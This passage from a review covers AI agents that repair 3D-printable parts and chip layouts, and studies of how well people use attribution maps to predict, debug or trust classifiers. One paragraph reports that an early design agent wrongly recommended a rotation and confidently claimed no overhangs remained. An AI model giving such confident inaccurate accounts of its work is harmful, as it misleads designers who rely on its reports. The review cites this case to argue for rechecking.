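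George, Keefe and colleagues (2026) recheck the repaired part in *AgentsCAD*, which deals with 3D printing in layers of melted plastic. A surface that overhangs too steeply has nothing beneath it to rest on. The system uses a fixed rule to find the overhangs, a language model to recommend changes, and other software to apply them. In the detailed test, on a birdhouse, the roofs of two round holes were overhangs. The system turned the birdhouse on its side, which fixed one hole, and gave the other a pointed, teardrop-shaped roof. It then applied the overhang rule again and found no faults.

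This amounts to an edit test followed by a rule check, but George and colleagues describe only this one part in detail and report no measurements of a printed birdhouse. The overhang rule also doesn't cover whether the part will do its job. For example, a teardrop-shaped hole may work as the entrance to a birdhouse but not as a mount for a bearing.

An early version of the system shows why the recheck matters. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no tools for computing rotations. It recommended turning a part by +45° when the right angle was −30°, and stated confidently that no overhangs remained. Once it had the tools, it made no such errors in any of the tests. Newer models may need less help, but a designer who can run the check has no reason to rely on the model's confident explanation instead.

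Repairs to chip layouts have been tested on a larger scale. *SCALE* (2026) uses 100 rule violations from a chip design that had passed an earlier version of the rules. General coding agents received the rules, the violation reports, pictures of the layout and the checking software. They struggled to fix violations without creating new ones nearby. *SCALE* attributes this difficulty to proprietary rules that apply only under certain conditions, and adds a model that diagnoses the cause of a violation and predicts how a fix would affect the connections. An edit test on a chip should therefore check the surrounding layout as well as the marked shapes.

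Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) do this in *EvoDRC* by letting agents preview the effect of each change before they make it. The software also protects part of the circuit's function by checking that it stays connected. On seven chip designs, it reduced violations by 73.5% overall relative to the benchmark's published baseline.

In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026), agents revise their designs for mechanical strength after each simulation. Their scores rose steadily as the average time per design went from about 10 minutes to nearly 70. These agents wrote the designs from a written brief, so they could change anything the brief left open. An engineer repairing one hole in a finished part has much less freedom.

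## What people manage to do with attribution maps

A designer has to interpret an attribution map to use it, and he can draw the wrong conclusion even from a faithful one. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 studies that measured how well people performed a task with attribution maps of images. Of the 47 that included a comparison without maps, 55% reported a benefit, 70% no effect and 30% harm. These add up to more than 100% because one study could find different effects under different conditions. Most participants were members of the public, and only six of the 68 studies used experts in the subject of the images.

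### Predicting what a classifier will do

A designer choosing between two changes has to guess how the classifier will respond to each. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a similar skill by asking 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones and the network's outputs for them. Half the participants also had maps from layer-wise relevance propagation for the 12 examples, but not for the photograph in question.

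People with maps were right 60.7% of the time and people without them 55.1%, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Both groups did worse than the 71% they would have scored by answering "yes" every time, because the network had detected the animal, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14 photographs. The participants couldn't have known that, however.

Across both groups, people correctly predicted the network's output 79% of the time when it had found the animal, but only 47% of the time when it had detected an animal that wasn't there and 37% of the time when it had missed one. They tended to assume that the network would be correct.

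The maps also changed what people noticed. When asked what the network responded to, people with maps mostly named features a map can highlight, such as legs or outlines. These made up 84% of the features they named, compared with 55% for people without maps, who more often mentioned the background or the colours. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps may draw attention away from properties that have no particular location. A designer looking at a map of a machine part could similarly study the highlighted hole and overlook its tolerance.

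Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, studied a task closer to editing a design. Participants with machine learning experience saw whether a network had classified a photograph as a train or a bus, and predicted whether blurring part of the photograph would change the classification. They were right 57% of the time without maps and 58% to 65% of the time with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. With artificial maps whose pattern revealed the answer, they were still right only 68% of the time. None of the differences was statistically significant.

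The study was small, with margins of error of 10 to 12 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. But the participants' written comments suggest that the maps could also distract them. Of the participants without maps, 83% noticed that blurring never changed a negative verdict, while only 12.5% of those with real maps mentioned this. One person with Grad-CAM maps concluded that the network detected streaks of similar colour.

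How much maps help seems to depend on what people have to learn from them. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), 1,150 people used maps in three scenarios. According to Müller, the maps helped people predict a biased classifier's verdicts and learn how a classifier distinguished two similar kinds of leaf. They didn't help people understand why a classifier confused two similar species of fox. The maps helped less when the distinguishing features looked more alike.

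This is discouraging for drilled parts, because a hole just within the depth limit looks almost the same as one just beyond it. A map would probably be more useful for showing that a classifier responds to an engraved part number.

### Spotting a faulty classifier

Müller found the most consistent benefits in studies where people looked for bugs or biases in a classifier. AI developers said in interviews that maps helped them form and test ideas about what a model relied on. They also tended to stop searching once they found one apparent problem, sometimes after only a few examples.

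In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, the predicted breeds and one of three kinds of map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale. The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound classifier, depending on the kind of map, and 1 or 2 for one trained with wrong labels. Participants rejected the classifier trained with wrong labels mainly because its predictions were wrong, which they could see without a map.

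Participants gave a classifier that relied on the background a median rating of 2 or 3. Most noticed that its maps didn't highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. This shortcut was clearly visible in the maps, but Adebayo and colleagues found in 2022 that maps were less useful when nobody suspected the shortcut.

Im's group also asked participants which of two classifiers was more likely to be right about a photograph. One classifier had learned to detect cars, vans and trucks instead of trains and buses. Participants chose correctly 68% of the time without maps, 80% with SmoothGrad maps during practice only, and 49% with SmoothGrad maps during both practice and the test. Neither difference was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Participants who had maps throughout tended to interpret each one separately, which may have kept them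 from noticing general patterns.

### Deciding whether one verdict is right

A designer with a rejected part usually wants to know whether to believe that rejection. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople to judge whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence in it, and most also saw either an attribution map or three similar photographs from the training data. One kind of map marked the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. The table gives the share of correct judgements.

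| Extra information | General photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal perturbation searches for a small area of the image that is enough to keep the classifier's confidence high. On general photographs, people did best when shown similar photographs, and the maps made little difference. On dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart, extremal perturbation and similar photographs both made people significantly less accurate.

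The test was deliberately hard. The classifier was wrong about two thirds of the photographs in the pool, and half of those errors came from images that the researchers had altered to fool it. On only the unaltered general photographs, in their natural proportions, people with maps scored up to 88.8%, compared with 84.8% for people with only the confidence score and 80.8% for the classifier alone. The map that ignored the classifier also helped here, so some of the benefit may have come just from pointing out the object.

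Nguyen and colleagues also found that three common automatic scores, which compare a map with the object's outline, poorly predicted how well people did. The hotspot studies scored their maps by a similar overlap, so their scores may not show how useful the maps would be to a chip designer.

### Where maps have helped

Müller argues that maps should help most when the hard part is finding where to look. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested such a task at a Siemens factory. They asked 48 workers to approve or reject 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects such as missing components. Every worker had a reference picture of a good board and a quality score from an AI system, and half also had a heatmap of the suspected defect.

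Workers' balanced accuracy was 96.3% with heatmaps and 88.6% without. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of good and defective boards that they judged correctly. Workers with heatmaps caught 93% of the defects instead of 82%, and took no longer. This study is the best evidence that a map can help someone in a factory, because the participants were experienced workers doing their normal job and the researchers assigned the heatmaps at random.

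Workers with heatmaps also overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 86.4% for workers without them, so the heatmaps seem to have made wrong verdicts easier to contest. But judging by its published accuracy, the AI was wrong about only five boards, so the difference is about half a board per worker. The larger benefit was that workers with heatmaps each overruled about ten fewer correct verdicts. Presumably they were more willing to accept a rejection once they could see the missing component.

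These heatmaps also differ somewhat from the attribution maps in design studies, because they marked where a board deviated from a faultless one and so pointed more directly at the defect. The workers could check the marked spot against the reference picture in a few seconds. A designer can check hole B against a written rule almost as easily, but has no such reference for a part that a robot can't grip.

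The same researchers asked 113 radiologists to check 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Balanced accuracy was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without. Both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled slightly fewer of the AI's errors (50.8% compared with 57.7%). That result again comes from only about five images, so it is weak evidence of harm, but it gives no sign that the heatmaps helped radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

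### Over-trust and false rejections

According to Müller's review, people tend to infer that a classifier is right when its map highlights something informative. In one study in the review, HIVE (Kim and colleagues, 2022), maps led people to accept wrong predictions. The maps for right and wrong predictions probably looked too similar for people to tell which predictions were wrong. In another study, maps helped doctors when patients had a disease but led them to diagnose it in healthy patients.

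A designer whose sound design is rejected is in the same position as a doctor whose healthy patient is classified as ill. This would be common with the drilled-hole classifier, since more than a quarter of its rejections in the main test were false. In such a case, the map may highlight a sound hole, and the designer may make it shallower. If the classifier then accepts the block, the change will seem to confirm that the hole was too deep, even if the bolt no longer fits.

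No one appears to have measured how often designers make this mistake. The medical results make it plausible that they do, and a more convincing map could make the mistake more likely. Müller describes a study in which well-placed, easily understood maps led people to agree with an AI whether or not it was right.

Most of these studies used classifiers that are now old, but a recent experiment also found that explanations can raise confidence without improving decisions. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw either an occlusion heatmap or a written explanation. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing the explanation. The table combines the results for both kinds of explanation.

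| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With an explanation as well | 48.8% | 3.81 |

In a second experiment with 100 people, adding heatmaps, written explanations or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference to accuracy. Written explanations did help with verbal logic questions. People who saw them were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the kind of help should match the task.

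*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) is a little more favourable to maps. Experts who had explanations in terms of named concepts were right 75% of the time, and those who also had maps were right 81.7% of the time, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

### When two methods disagree

A designer may try to check a map by computing a second one with a different method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared less about the exact numbers than about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

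The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Suppose one method ranks a block's top three dimensions as hole depth, hole diameter and block width, and another ranks them as hole diameter, hole depth and corner radius. The lists share two of three dimensions, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement counts only features in the same position on both lists, so it is 0.

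Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on tables, text and photographs. For a network that predicted the risk of reoffending from seven facts about a defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for some defendants. Feature agreement, the share of top features that two methods have in common, looked better, but they calculated it for the top five of seven features. Any two lists of five must then share at least three, and two random lists would have an average agreement of 0.71. For news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words.

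For photographs, how well the methods agreed depended on whether they scored whole regions or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored regions, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. A designer may therefore get more consistent maps by attributing the score to whole holes or wires instead of voxels or pixels, although two methods can agree and both be wrong.

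The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP most often, in 67% of the disagreements that included it, and gradient times input least often, at 7%. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Of the 14 people who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was.

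A designer who chooses between attribution maps by intuition risks missing evidence that the classifier has learned the wrong rule. If he already suspects hole B, he will prefer the map that highlights it, and may dismiss a map that correctly shows the classifier responding to hole A.

The methods compute different quantities, so they can disagree even when neither has failed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same units, then comparing how they treat missing features. If the two maps still highlight different holes, the designer can use the edit test on each hole.

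### Nobody has measured repairs

Studies with designers and engineers are rare, and none of the studies above measured whether a map led to a correct or faster repair. None of Müller's 68 studies included a repair task either. The closest experiment is probably one in which experienced chess players used maps to choose their moves. One kind of map helped them, and two others made them play worse. There appears to be no repair experiment with mechanical engineers, chip designers, architects or chemists, which is a serious gap for a tool that is supposed to help people fix designs.

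Interface designers have come closest. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) describes a network that predicts whether people will think they can tap an element on a phone screen. The researchers showed its predictions and heatmaps to professional designers, who had an average of 11 years' experience, and asked how they would make the element look more or less tappable.

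The researchers analysed feedback from 13 designers. Two called the heatmap useful and four found it confusing. At least five liked a different explanation, which showed similar elements that the network considered tappable next to ones it didn't. Some wanted the system to suggest a change directly, such as more colour contrast. The researchers didn't test whether the designers' own suggestions would have worked, so the study doesn't show which explanations helped them.

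Engineers in another industry also preferred a recommendation to a breakdown of causes. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) uses SHAP values to explain why software recommended new settings for an ore-crushing machine, and a language model to turn those values into text. Two process engineers and a specialist in these machines found the text helpful and accurate, but they skipped the detailed attributions and looked for the recommended setting. One didn't understand the section on SHAP values, so the researchers removed the raw numbers. They plan a formal user study.

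Other recent studies have mostly asked people to recognise objects or rate maps. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people tried to name an object from a heatmap and a partly hidden picture, then chose the clearest of four heatmaps. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students whether maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classifier. A high trust rating doesn't show whether the person would still trust the classifier when it was wrong.

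The drilled-hole system would make a repair experiment fairly easy, because its program can generate any number of parts with known faults. Researchers could ask engineers to repair a mixture of correctly and falsely rejected parts while meeting requirements such as a minimum bolt length. One group would see only the verdict, a second would also see an attribution map, and a third would see the verdict and the most similar accepted part. The researchers could then record how long each repair took, whether the part passed the rule check and still met its requirements, and how often people altered a hole that had no fault.
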